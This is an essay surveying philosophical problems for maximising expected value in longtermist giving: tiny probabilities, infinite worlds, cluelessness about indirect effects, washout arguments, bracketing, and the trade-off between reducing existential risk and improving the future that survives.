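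A government that spends money to cut a serious risk by one in 100,000 doesn't seem fanatical. People often make sacrifices that will probably prove pointless. Russell describes a woman named Kayla who misses her mother's birthday party because her cough might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. She knows the cough is probably from an allergy, but she is right to stay away if the chance of infecting him is high enough.

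Shivani's case is harder, because one in ten billion is a much smaller probability. If she ignored any chance below one in a billion, she would have no reason to give to AI safety. But if she and nineteen similar donors pooled their money, their combined chance would be one in 500 million, and they would have to take it seriously. It seems strange that the reason to give should depend on whether the donors pool their money.

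A threshold might not apply to her donation. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% without her money, it is 0.1% minus one in ten billion with it, and neither chance is small enough to ignore. The threshold would rule out her donation only if it applied to the chance that her money makes a difference, as well as to the chance of each outcome.

The upper limit in the earlier formula doesn't rule out her donation either. With K at a trillion, preventing extinction is worth almost 1 even on the restricted estimate, so a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing it is worth about 10⁻¹⁰. Spending $10,000 on bednets saves about 2.5 lives, worth at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹². If Greaves and MacAskill are right about what the money can do, spending it on AI safety would still be nearly 60 times better.

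The case depends on tiny probabilities when its numbers come from the largest futures or from very small effects. For example, one version of Tarsney's space settlement model relied on assumptions with a combined probability of about one in a trillion. Someone who refuses to act on such odds can still accept a case for reducing existential risk based on the restricted estimate, but that case relies on a guess about how much AI safety work achieves.

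### Wanting to make a difference

Many donors who accept these figures would still rather buy bednets, because they don't want to give away their money and achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that such donors dislike risk in the good they do themselves, which is different from disliking risk in how well the world goes. Extinction is already a risk to the world, so someone who dislikes the second kind of risk may have more reason to prevent it, though Pettigrew's example shows that they may instead have less.

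The two attitudes can lead to different choices even when a donor acts alone. In this example, a coin toss determines how good the world will be:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Option A adds 10 units however the coin lands, while B adds either nothing or 25. A donor who dislikes risk in their own contribution may therefore choose A. But the world's total value has an even chance of being 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 25 under B. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

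When several people think this way, their combined choices can guarantee a worse result. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equal to losing half a life, so it adds 1.5. A risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both men choose one, exactly one of them will succeed. Each prefers a sure 1.5 to an even chance of 4 or 0, so they both choose the safe project and add 3 in total. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to add 4.

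Ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to very similar problems, according to work by Petra Kosonen that Greaves and colleagues cite. They don't conclude that wanting to make a difference is wrong. A donor might reasonably want their own life to have achieved something, but that is a different aim from wanting the world to go as well as possible. Someone who wants to maximise total value has no reason to care who makes the difference.

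Reducing existential risk differs from Rio and Renzo's choice because working together doesn't remove the risk of failure. If 100,000 donors like Shivani all gave to bednets, they would save about 250,000 lives. If they all gave to AI safety, they would add a billion lives in expectation on the restricted estimate, but there would still be a 99.999% chance that their money made no difference.

Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy only over a long run of choices, and that nobody lives long enough for extreme gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that the value of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so even fanatical gambles will succeed overall if enough people take them. This is a good reply if the gambles are independent, as they might be if thousands of researchers each look for a cure for a different disease. But donors trying to prevent human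 extinction are all betting on the same event, because humanity can go extinct only once.

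## When the total is infinite

The gambles so far all had finite payoffs, but the world may already contain infinite value. A maximiser would then have a more basic problem than tiny probabilities, because nothing anyone does can make an infinite total larger.

### Why infinity is hard to rule out

*Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell, 2018) gives two reasons from cosmology to think the universe may be infinite. Measurements suggest that space is flat, and in the simplest models a flat universe goes on for ever. Inflation, an influential account of the universe's first moments, typically implies that new regions of ordinary space keep forming without end, and infinitely many of them could support life.

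Most of those lives would be beyond our reach. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, think we can probably affect only a finite part of the universe, since nothing travels faster than light and the universe is running down towards a state that can't support life as we know it. But they can't rule out some exceptions. Our descendants might create new universes, or build computers that complete infinitely many steps. After everything else has died, random fluctuations might go on producing conscious brains for ever. None of this is established physics, but it would be rash to give it no chance.

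Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the *expected* size of the future can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century, but we don't know what it is. We give a probability of 1/2 to a risk of 10%, 1/4 to a risk of 5%, 1/8 to a risk of 2.5%, and so on. Humanity would last ten centuries on average if the risk were 10%, twenty if it were 5%, and forty if it were 2.5%. Weighted by its probability, each possibility adds five centuries to the expected duration, which is infinite because there are infinitely many possibilities.

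### The St Petersburg gamble

This calculation has the same structure as the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2ⁿ happy lives. The expected number of lives is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every possible payoff is finite, yet someone who ranks options by expected value should give up any finite number of lives to play once.

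No valuation of the gamble seems right. An infinite value is too high, because the player will win only a finite number of lives whatever happens. But any finite value, such as 100 lives, is too low. A version that stops after 101 tosses has an expected value of 101 lives, and the full gamble is better than that. Standard expected values also can't distinguish the gamble from a 50% chance of playing it, or from a version with every payoff doubled, since all three are infinite.

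### Paralysis, and a partial cure

If the universe already contains infinite value, saving or killing a billion people leaves the total unchanged, because adding a billion to ∞ or subtracting a billion from it still gives ∞. If the universe also contains infinite suffering, the total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom called the result infinitarian paralysis. The problem arises even for a maximiser who thinks the universe is probably finite, because a one-in-a-million chance of infinite value already has an expected value of ∞, whatever the maximiser does.

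A simple repair is to add up the *differences* between two worlds instead of comparing their totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson give an example like this one:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Almost every serious proposal for ranking infinite worlds is consistent with this rule. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend it to uncertain choices by ignoring everyone whose prospects are the same whichever option we choose. For instance, our actions might determine which brains appear by chance in the distant future, but we have no idea how, so we leave those brains out of the comparison.

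This removes the paralysis for any decision whose predictable effects are finite. But preventing extinction may not be such a decision, because it slightly raises the chance that our descendants will create infinitely many people. If all of those people would have good lives, we can still compare the options easily, because a 51% chance that they exist is better than a 50% chance. But suppose infinitely many would have lives worth 1 and infinitely many would have lives worth −1. The sum is zero if we pair each good life with a bad one, but infinite if we count two good lives for every bad one, which we can do without running out of either.

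Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects would either strengthen the case for longtermism or leave many of our options incomparable, meaning that none is better than another, nor are they equally good. They hope that the incomparability is limited, but admit that nobody has yet shown this.

### Better for everyone, or just rearranged?

Two principles that fit together easily in finite worlds conflict in infinite ones. The Pareto principle is that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the second while nobody is worse off, the second is better. Anonymity is the idea that it doesn't matter *who* has which level of welfare. Askell adapts an example from Hamkins and Montero, in which there is one person for every whole number, positive or negative:

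| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Second world | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Everyone is one unit better off in the second world, so by Pareto it is better. But each world has exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare. We can turn the first into the second by moving each level along to the next person, so by anonymity the two worlds are equally good.

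Most theorists keep Pareto and apply anonymity only when finitely many people change places. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) instead requires only that reshuffling the people in both worlds in the same way never changes which world is better. This requirement is compatible with Pareto, but Askell shows that a very similar one has serious drawbacks.

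Her argument applies to a pair of universes that Ord describes. In one, which we can call Bright, 99% of the people on every planet are happy and the rest are miserable. In the other, Bleak, only 1% are happy. Suppose that no person exists in both universes, and that Bright is at least as good as Bleak.

1. Exchange the populations. New Bright has the same pattern of happiness as Bright but contains Bleak's people, and New Bleak has Bleak's pattern but contains Bright's people. If it doesn't matter who is who, New Bright is at least as good as New Bleak.
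2. New Bleak has infinitely many happy places, so there is room in them for everyone who was happy in Bright and for some who weren't. By Pareto, New Bleak is better than Bright.
3. In the same way, we can fill New Bright's happy places using only some of the people who were happy in Bleak. By Pareto, Bleak is better than New Bright.
4. New Bleak is therefore better than Bright, which is at least as good as Bleak, which is better than New Bright, which is at least as good as New Bleak. New Bleak would have to be better than itself.

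The same steps show that Bleak isn't at least as good as Bright, so the two are incomparable. Askell thinks we may have to accept this, because giving up any of the premises is worse. But it is hard to accept, because a maximiser who could choose which of these universes to create would have no reason to choose Bright.

We could avoid this by letting it matter *where* people are. Any large region of Bright contains far more happiness than an equally large region of Bleak. But the philosopher James Cain showed that counting by place or time can conflict with counting by person. He imagined infinitely many immortal people, all happy except those inside a sphere of suffering that grows by a foot a year. At any moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy. Yet the sphere eventually reaches everyone, and they then suffer for ever. In the opposite universe, everyone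 suffers except those inside a growing sphere of happiness. The first universe is better at every moment but worse for every person. Askell favours counting by person, which seems right if moments matter only because of the people who live through them.

### Ord's proposal

Ord thinks much of the trouble comes from using a number system with only one positive infinity. Mathematicians usually define an infinite sum as the limit of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, and those of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …. Both lists grow without bound, so both sums equal ∞, even though each total in the second list is twice the matching total in the first.

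His method keeps the whole list:

1. Put the values in order, for example year by year.
2. Write down the running total after each one.
3. Treat the entire list of running totals as a single number, called a *hyperreal* number. The list 1, 2, 3, … is the infinite number ω (omega).
4. Do arithmetic on these lists position by position. Doubling every entry in 1, 2, 3, … gives 2, 4, 6, …, so that list is 2ω.

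A list that is higher than another from some point onwards is the larger number.

| Value in each year | Running totals | Standard sum | Ord's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ∞ | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | ∞ | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ∞ | ω − 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ∞ | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1, … (1 only in years that are square numbers) | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | ∞ | about √ω |

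With these numbers, helping one person in an infinite world raises the total by exactly the amount that person benefits. A 50% chance of an infinite total ω is worth ω/2, so a higher chance of an endless good future is worth more than a lower one.

Ord applies the method to a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could live for ever on a finite supply of energy if it hibernated for longer and longer between periods of activity. This future is as good as one without hibernation by standard sums, but under Ord's method it may be worth only about log(ω), a vanishingly small fraction of ω.

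### Where the answer is arbitrary

Suppose the values alternate between good and bad and keep growing in size: 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The odd-numbered totals rise without limit and the even-numbered ones fall without limit, so neither this list nor its negative stays above zero.

To treat such a list as one number, we need an *ultrafilter*, a consistent way of sorting every set of positions into "large" and "not large" so that, for any set, either it or its complement is large. Two lists are the same number if they match on a large set. If the set of odd positions is large, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2 and the history is infinitely good. If the set of even positions is large instead, the sum is −ω/2 and the same history is infinitely bad.

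Nothing about the history determines which ultrafilter to use, an objection that Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) also raises. Nobody can write an ultrafilter of this kind down in full, because proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. Ord's solution is to accept a claim as definitely true only if it holds on every ultrafilter. Adding 7 units to any year of this history makes the history better by 7 on every ultrafilter. We can therefore know that an act improves the history without knowing whether the history is good. That is enough to choose how to improve a future that will exist anyway, but not to decide whether such a future should exist.

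No rival method can remove the problem completely. According to Ord, work by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey shows that any ranking of infinite welfare streams that satisfies Pareto and anonymity for finite swaps either leaves some pairs unranked or needs the axiom of choice.

Weakening Pareto helps only in special cases. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) uses a version in which a change has to count as an improvement only if it leaves no generation worse off and all but finitely many better off. The paper gives an explicit formula that satisfies this and full anonymity when the possible levels of welfare are 1, 2, 3 and so on. No such formula exists if welfare can take any value between 0 and 1. Someone who wants to maximise total value could also hardly accept the paper's formula, because it ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 100, 1, 100,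 … as equally good. It starts by counting the generations at the lowest level, and both have infinitely many at level 1.

### Why the order matters

Ord's sums also depend on the order in which we add the terms. In the St Petersburg gamble, adding one term for each toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω. Ord instead goes through the possible payoffs one at a time, starting with 1 life, 2 lives and 3 lives. Only powers of two can occur, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …, which comes to about log₂(ω), an infinite number smaller than any fraction of ω.

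Delaying a stream of value also lowers its total. Putting an empty year in front of 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω less. It seems wrong that a good future should lose infinite value by starting a year late. Ord replies that anyone who accepts Pareto has to say this, because taking one unit away from every year of the original produces the same stream.

The reply is convincing for years, which come in a natural order, but people have no natural order. *Infinite utility* (2021) notes that many principles for ranking infinite worlds are sensitive to order in this way, and Ord says he can't see how to apply his method to an unordered set of people. Instead, he adds up the value inside a sphere that grows from a central point in space.

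The choice of centre can then decide the result. In a universe divided by an endless flat boundary, with happy people on one side and equally unhappy people on the other, a sphere centred on the boundary always has a total of zero, but a sphere centred a light year into the happy side has a total that grows without limit as it expands. Since physics gives no privileged centre, Ord concedes that the theory needs substantial further work before it can apply to a realistic universe. This is a serious gap for a goal meant to count every life equally wherever it is lived.

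### Other ways to deal with infinity

Discounting future welfare makes the sum of an endless future finite, provided that welfare at each time has an upper limit. It doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive at once, and Tarsney and Wilkinson note that we might have to discount by distance as well. Putting an upper limit on value also keeps expected values finite. Ord objects that both approaches change our values in ordinary finite cases to solve a technical problem about infinite ones. This is a good objection to adopting either approach because of infinity, but it doesn't affect the other arguments for them.

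The closest alternative is the overtaking criterion, on which one future is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Rules that compare expanding regions of space work similarly. When Ord ranks futures only where every ultrafilter agrees, his ranking is identical to the overtaking criterion's. The hyperreals add a measure of *how much* better one future is, which we need to compare gambles. The overtaking criterion ranks 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, …, but it can't compare a 60% chance of the first with the certainty of the second. With Ord's numbers, the gamble is worth 1.2ω and the certainty is worth ω.

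The reason to rank gambles by these numbers is less clear. A reader of Ord's online summary, *evaluating the infinite*, pointed out that the standard argument for maximising expected value assumes that nothing is infinitely better than anything else, which Ord rejects. Ord replied that there are probably other ways to justify expected value, but that checking this may take some care.

Ord's theory is also fanatical. A chance of one in 10³⁰ of an endless good future is worth ω/10³⁰, which is more than any finite number of lives. A maximiser who accepts this should judge every option by how it changes the chances of infinite futures, and use the estimates of 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives only to break ties. He suspects that the answer is to limit how much morality can demand of us, and leave the values as they are.

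## Not knowing which actions help

Even if the total is finite, a maximiser has to know which actions would raise it. This is hard to judge because nearly everything we do changes who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, which delays or speeds up others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. The child who is born will do things throughout their life that the other child would not have done, and the differences will spread through later generations.

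An act meant to help can have terrible consequences. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral music director who said that, as a boy, he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

### Effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves points out that an action's good and bad surprises probably won't cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value. Their total will be about 80 units from zero on average, or about 800 with a million effects. Totals that large can easily outweigh the small foreseeable benefit of helping the old lady, so helping her has only about a 50% chance of turning out better than walking past.

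However, the surprises cancel in *expected* value. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If we give both the same probability, they don't affect which option is better, and we can decide by the effects we foresee. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance *simple cluelessness*.

The philosopher James Lenman had rejected this solution in 2000. It relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is 50% if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 10% if they are ten colours including red. Greaves replies that this only rules out applying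 the principle to every way of dividing up the possibilities. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, so it would be arbitrary to think one more likely. This seems right, and it removes the problem for most everyday kindnesses.

### Reasons on both sides

The harder cases are ones of *complex cluelessness*, where we have some reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

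Greaves's example is giving away bednets. Saving children's lives adds to the population, but parents who are less afraid of losing children may have fewer of them. Mogensen reports that studies disagree about whether births fall by as much as deaths. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign charities may also make governments less inclined to provide good healthcare themselves. The arguments for good and bad effects are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

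Attempts to prevent extinction face the same difficulty. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, cite an example from the philosopher Simon Friederich: research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, may help someone to build a biological weapon. Suppose that if such a research programme works as intended, it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and if it backfires, it raises the risk by three in a million. With a probability p that it works, the expected reduction, in millionths, is

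p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The programme does good in expectation if p is above 75% and harm if p is lower. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, it adds an expected 4 million lives if p is 76% and loses 4 million if p is 74%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities.

### A range of probabilities

One response is to make a best guess and act on it. Greaves and Mogensen explore another, called having *imprecise credences*, which replaces the single probability with a range. Someone might say only that the programme has between a 60% and 90% chance of working.

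We then need a new rule for comparing options. Under the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value for every probability in the range, and we may choose any option unless another is better.

| Chance that the research works | Expected change in extinction risk | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.6 in a million | −60 million |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
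| 90% | −0.6 in a million | +60 million |

The programme's value runs from a loss of 60 million lives to a gain of 60 million. Doing nothing adds no lives, which falls within that range, so the programme is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two are not equally good either, because then any small bonus would make the programme better. If it also saved 1,000 people now, its value would still run from a loss of nearly 60 million lives to a gain of just over 60 million, so it still would not be better than doing nothing.

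Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between bednets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Bednets can save a life for less. But he points out that a change in extinction risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh that life, and we don't know which charity makes extinction less likely. Someone who cares only about total value may therefore choose either. He expects the same to hold for projects aimed directly at the far future, because we have no good evidence that they work.

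He admits that he can't prove our probabilities should be spread so widely, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of *effective altruists*, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. But he can't find a decision theory that supports those recommendations without understating our ignorance.

A problem with the maximality rule is that it can let you turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose your probability for some event is between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does. A second bet pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule lets you turn down each in turn because each has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range. An alternative rule avoids this result by comparing options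 by their lowest expected value, but Mogensen thinks it is too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality.

Greaves is less sure that the problem is serious. People who choose a job, decide whether to have children or vote on whether to go to war also face opposing reasons that they can't weigh precisely. Most of them use their judgement without being troubled by the imprecision. A donor might reasonably do the same, though donors seldom find out whether they judged well.

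### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

Greaves and MacAskill accept that their probabilities are partly arbitrary, but argue that this doesn't make every probability reasonable. Suppose someone expects only 10¹⁴ future lives, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 0.001% of such catastrophes. By these figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think this combination is unreasonable as a best guess and, less confidently, doubt that it belongs in any reasonable range.

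This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI safety work achieves very little, but it still assumes a gain, even if only 0.001 lives. In the pathogen example, the problem comes from probabilities under which the work is expected to do harm. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. They may be right, but work with a 60% chance of success is still harmful on average if failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good.

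They also consider *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn. Similarly, a donor might prefer bednets because we can measure what they do.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in the difference one donor makes. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from the second urn is red, and you can add a $100 bet on black from either urn. Betting on the second urn guarantees you $100, so the bet that is more ambiguous on its own removes all the ambiguity from your total winnings. Estimates of extinction risk already vary enormously, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes the risk more ambiguous.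 In any case, they consider ambiguity aversion irrational.

### Paying for research first

Someone who doesn't know which projects help could pay to find out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this may have a high expected value even if no existing project does.

The pathogen example shows why. Suppose a study could establish whether the programme would work or backfire, and a government would run the programme only if the study showed it would work. The study would then have a 60% to 90% chance of reducing the risk by one in a million, and would otherwise change nothing, so its expected benefit is between 60 and 90 million lives. The study is therefore better than doing nothing at every probability in the range, although the programme itself is not.

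This result depends on the quality of the study. If it gave the right answer only 60% of the time and the government always followed it, the expected effect would range from a loss of 12 million lives to a gain of 42 million. A study can also do harm directly, by drawing attention to a danger and giving ideas to people who want to exploit it. Research is still the most promising option for someone who can't tell which projects help, provided it is accurate and decision-makers act on it sensibly.

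### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, gives three arguments that what we expect to happen more than a billion years from now should have no influence on our decisions.

The *infinite washout* argument is a version of the paralysis that Bostrom described. If everything we do has infinitely many good and bad effects, we can't use standard expected values to rank giving a million dollars to charity above using the money to burn down a neighbour's house. Tarsney and Wilkinson's method may avoid this problem by ignoring people whose prospects are the same whichever option we choose.

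The *cluelessness* argument compares the usual case for preventing extinction with arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one of these, humans will almost certainly destroy themselves within 10,000 years and damage the planet in the process. Schwitzgebel supposes that Earth is worth X a year with humans, X/100 with dolphins and other species but no humans, and X/200 after a catastrophe caused by humans. Over a billion years, the total is about 10 million X if humans die out peacefully now, compared with about 5 million X if they survive until the catastrophe.

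In another example, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but otherwise makes the survivors more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction per century from 2% to 1.9%. The war therefore raises humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%.

Schwitzgebel uses these stories to show that such arguments are easy to invent and hard to test, not to recommend extinction or war. The stories are also fragile. A 0.6% chance that humans would flourish for the whole billion years would reverse the dolphin calculation, and the war brings no gain if the later risk falls only to 1.95%. But he could reply that the usual case for preventing extinction is just as fragile.

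According to the *negligibility* argument, even if we know which actions help, their effects are very unlikely to last. If an action has a 50% chance of losing its good effects in each century, its chance of still doing good after a billion years is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. More generously, Schwitzgebel also allows a 1% chance that humanity, having survived the next 10,000 years, becomes almost completely safe, with only a 1% risk of losing the good effects in each later million years. If it does, the effects have a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

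These generous figures weaken the case less than he suggests. At a 1% risk per million years, an effect lasts 100 million years on average. A 1% chance of such an effect adds a million years in expectation. At ten billion people per century, that comes to 10¹⁴ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Most of the expected value comes before the billionth year, even if the argument shows that we can ignore that year.

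Schwitzgebel thinks we should look about a thousand years ahead, and he supports many of the longtermists' practical proposals on that basis. At ten billion people per century, there would be 10¹¹ lives in that time. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.1 lives, still four times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets. The result again depends on AI safety work being more likely to help than to harm.

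### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even when we use a range of probabilities, we assume that we have listed the relevant possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force and never considered that science could transform the world. We are probably overlooking relevant possibilities too, a problem called *unawareness*.

They reply that we can add a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value like any other. Also, they only need to show that *some* known option does a lot of good for the far future, so it doesn't matter if there is a better one that nobody has thought of.

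Kollin and colleagues object that we have no principled way to choose the numbers for the catch-all. Suppose we were certain that a project's known effects would lower extinction risk by 0.6 in a million. We then give a 10% probability to effects we haven't thought of, which might lower or raise the risk by ten in a million on average. The expected result runs from a reduction of 1.54 in a million to an increase of 0.46 in a million, so we no longer know whether the project helps.

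DiGiovanni (2025) concludes in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that once we allow for what we are unaware of, the expected values of our options are too imprecise to compare, and an impartial altruist should suspend judgement about which is better. *The Train to Arbitraryland* quotes the argument as applying to any pair of actions, which informal judgement can't rank either.

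The drawback is that impartial concern for everyone no longer determines what we should do. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that this is counterintuitive, but attributes it to the enormous ambition of impartial consequentialism rather than to the decision rule. In *Cluelessness and rational choice*, Herlitz (2019) had taken the milder view that effective altruists should accept that their principles only partly determine what they ought to do. A donor could then choose between the remaining options on other grounds.

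A character in *The Train to Arbitraryland* uses hypothetical cases to argue that the most radical version of the thesis is implausible. Schwitzgebel gives a good example when he accepts that, if we could obliterate the Earth, we could reasonably expect this to make the distant future worse. If he is right, unawareness doesn't make every pair of actions incomparable. But most donors choose between options whose effects are far harder to predict.

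*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities. In the pathogen example, if the range starts at 76%, the programme is better than doing nothing, but if it starts at 74%, the two are incomparable. It seems wrong for the comparison to depend on an outlier that we could just as well have left out. Giving less weight to less justified probabilities would avoid this, but the choice of weights may be just as arbitrary.

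### Setting aside what we can't judge

Kollin and colleagues try to recover some guidance by ignoring the effects we are clueless about, an approach they call *bracketing*. In their example, we can pay for bednets that save a child from malaria, which is worth 10, or grant a child's wish, which is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that they run out is 30% if we grant the wish, and between 30% and 80% if we pay for bednets. Granting the wish then has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the bednets could be anywhere from −60 to 15, so we can't say which is better overall. If we set aside the effects on future generations, the bednets are better, because 10 is more than 1.

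The simplest version, *bottom-up* bracketing, ignores each person for whom we can't tell which option is better. Kollin and colleagues show that it can favour an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose the first option gives Ann 1 unit and the second gives her nothing. If an event of unknown probability happens, the first option also gives Bob 10 and the second gives Cara 20. If it doesn't happen, the first gives Cara 10 and the second gives Bob 20. We can't tell which option is better for Bob or for Cara, so we ignore them both and choose the first option for Ann's sake. Yet its total is certain to be 11, and the second option's 20. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) nevertheless presents this version as a "person-centered" response to cluelessness.

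Kollin and colleagues prefer *top-down* bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom we can compare the options. In Ann's case we can compare them for all three people together, so the option worth 20 wins. The cost is that the rankings can go in a circle:

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
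| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If we know nothing about the chance of the event, we can't tell whether A or B is better for the second person, so we choose A over B for the first person's sake. We choose B over C for the same reason. But C has a higher total than A whether or not the event happens, so we choose C over A.

Someone with circular rankings might agree to a series of trades that leaves everyone worse off. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first ruling out any plan that is worse than another available plan by the ordinary standard. They concede that their rule may not always recommend gathering information, even when doing so seems clearly right. This is a serious drawback because people who don't know which actions help have the most to gain from research.

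Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people now, because we are usually more clueless about effects on future people. Top-down bracketing never contradicts a clear judgement about which action produces more total value, so even a maximiser could use it when no such judgement is possible. If such cases are as common as they think, that maximiser would often help people now, for example by buying bednets.

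## Preventing catastrophe or improving the future that survives

Nobody can trace an action's effects through all of history, so someone who wants to maximise total value needs a simpler target. Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A donor who follows this rule compares projects only by how much each one lowers existential risk.

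Maxipok ignores differences between the futures that avoid catastrophe. This does little harm if those futures are all about equally good. Suppose every possible future is worth either nothing or between 95 and 100 units. Preventing a catastrophe then gains at least 95 units, while improving a future that would be good anyway gains at most 5. Bostrom accepted that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

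In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue against this assumption, which they call *Dichotomy*. It holds that likely futures cluster near zero and near some high level in value, that few lie in between, and that nothing we do can move the future outside the two clusters. They point out that Dichotomy would be odd if one person became dictator of the world for ever, because the result could presumably be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted.

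### A safer world that is worth less

MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's value into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. Count a catastrophe as zero. If an action changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁, it adds

P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term on the right is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the surviving future better. Under Maxipok, we consider only existential impact.

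In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without a world government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the calculation is:

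- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it would reduce the future's value by about 4%. The change would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 5%.

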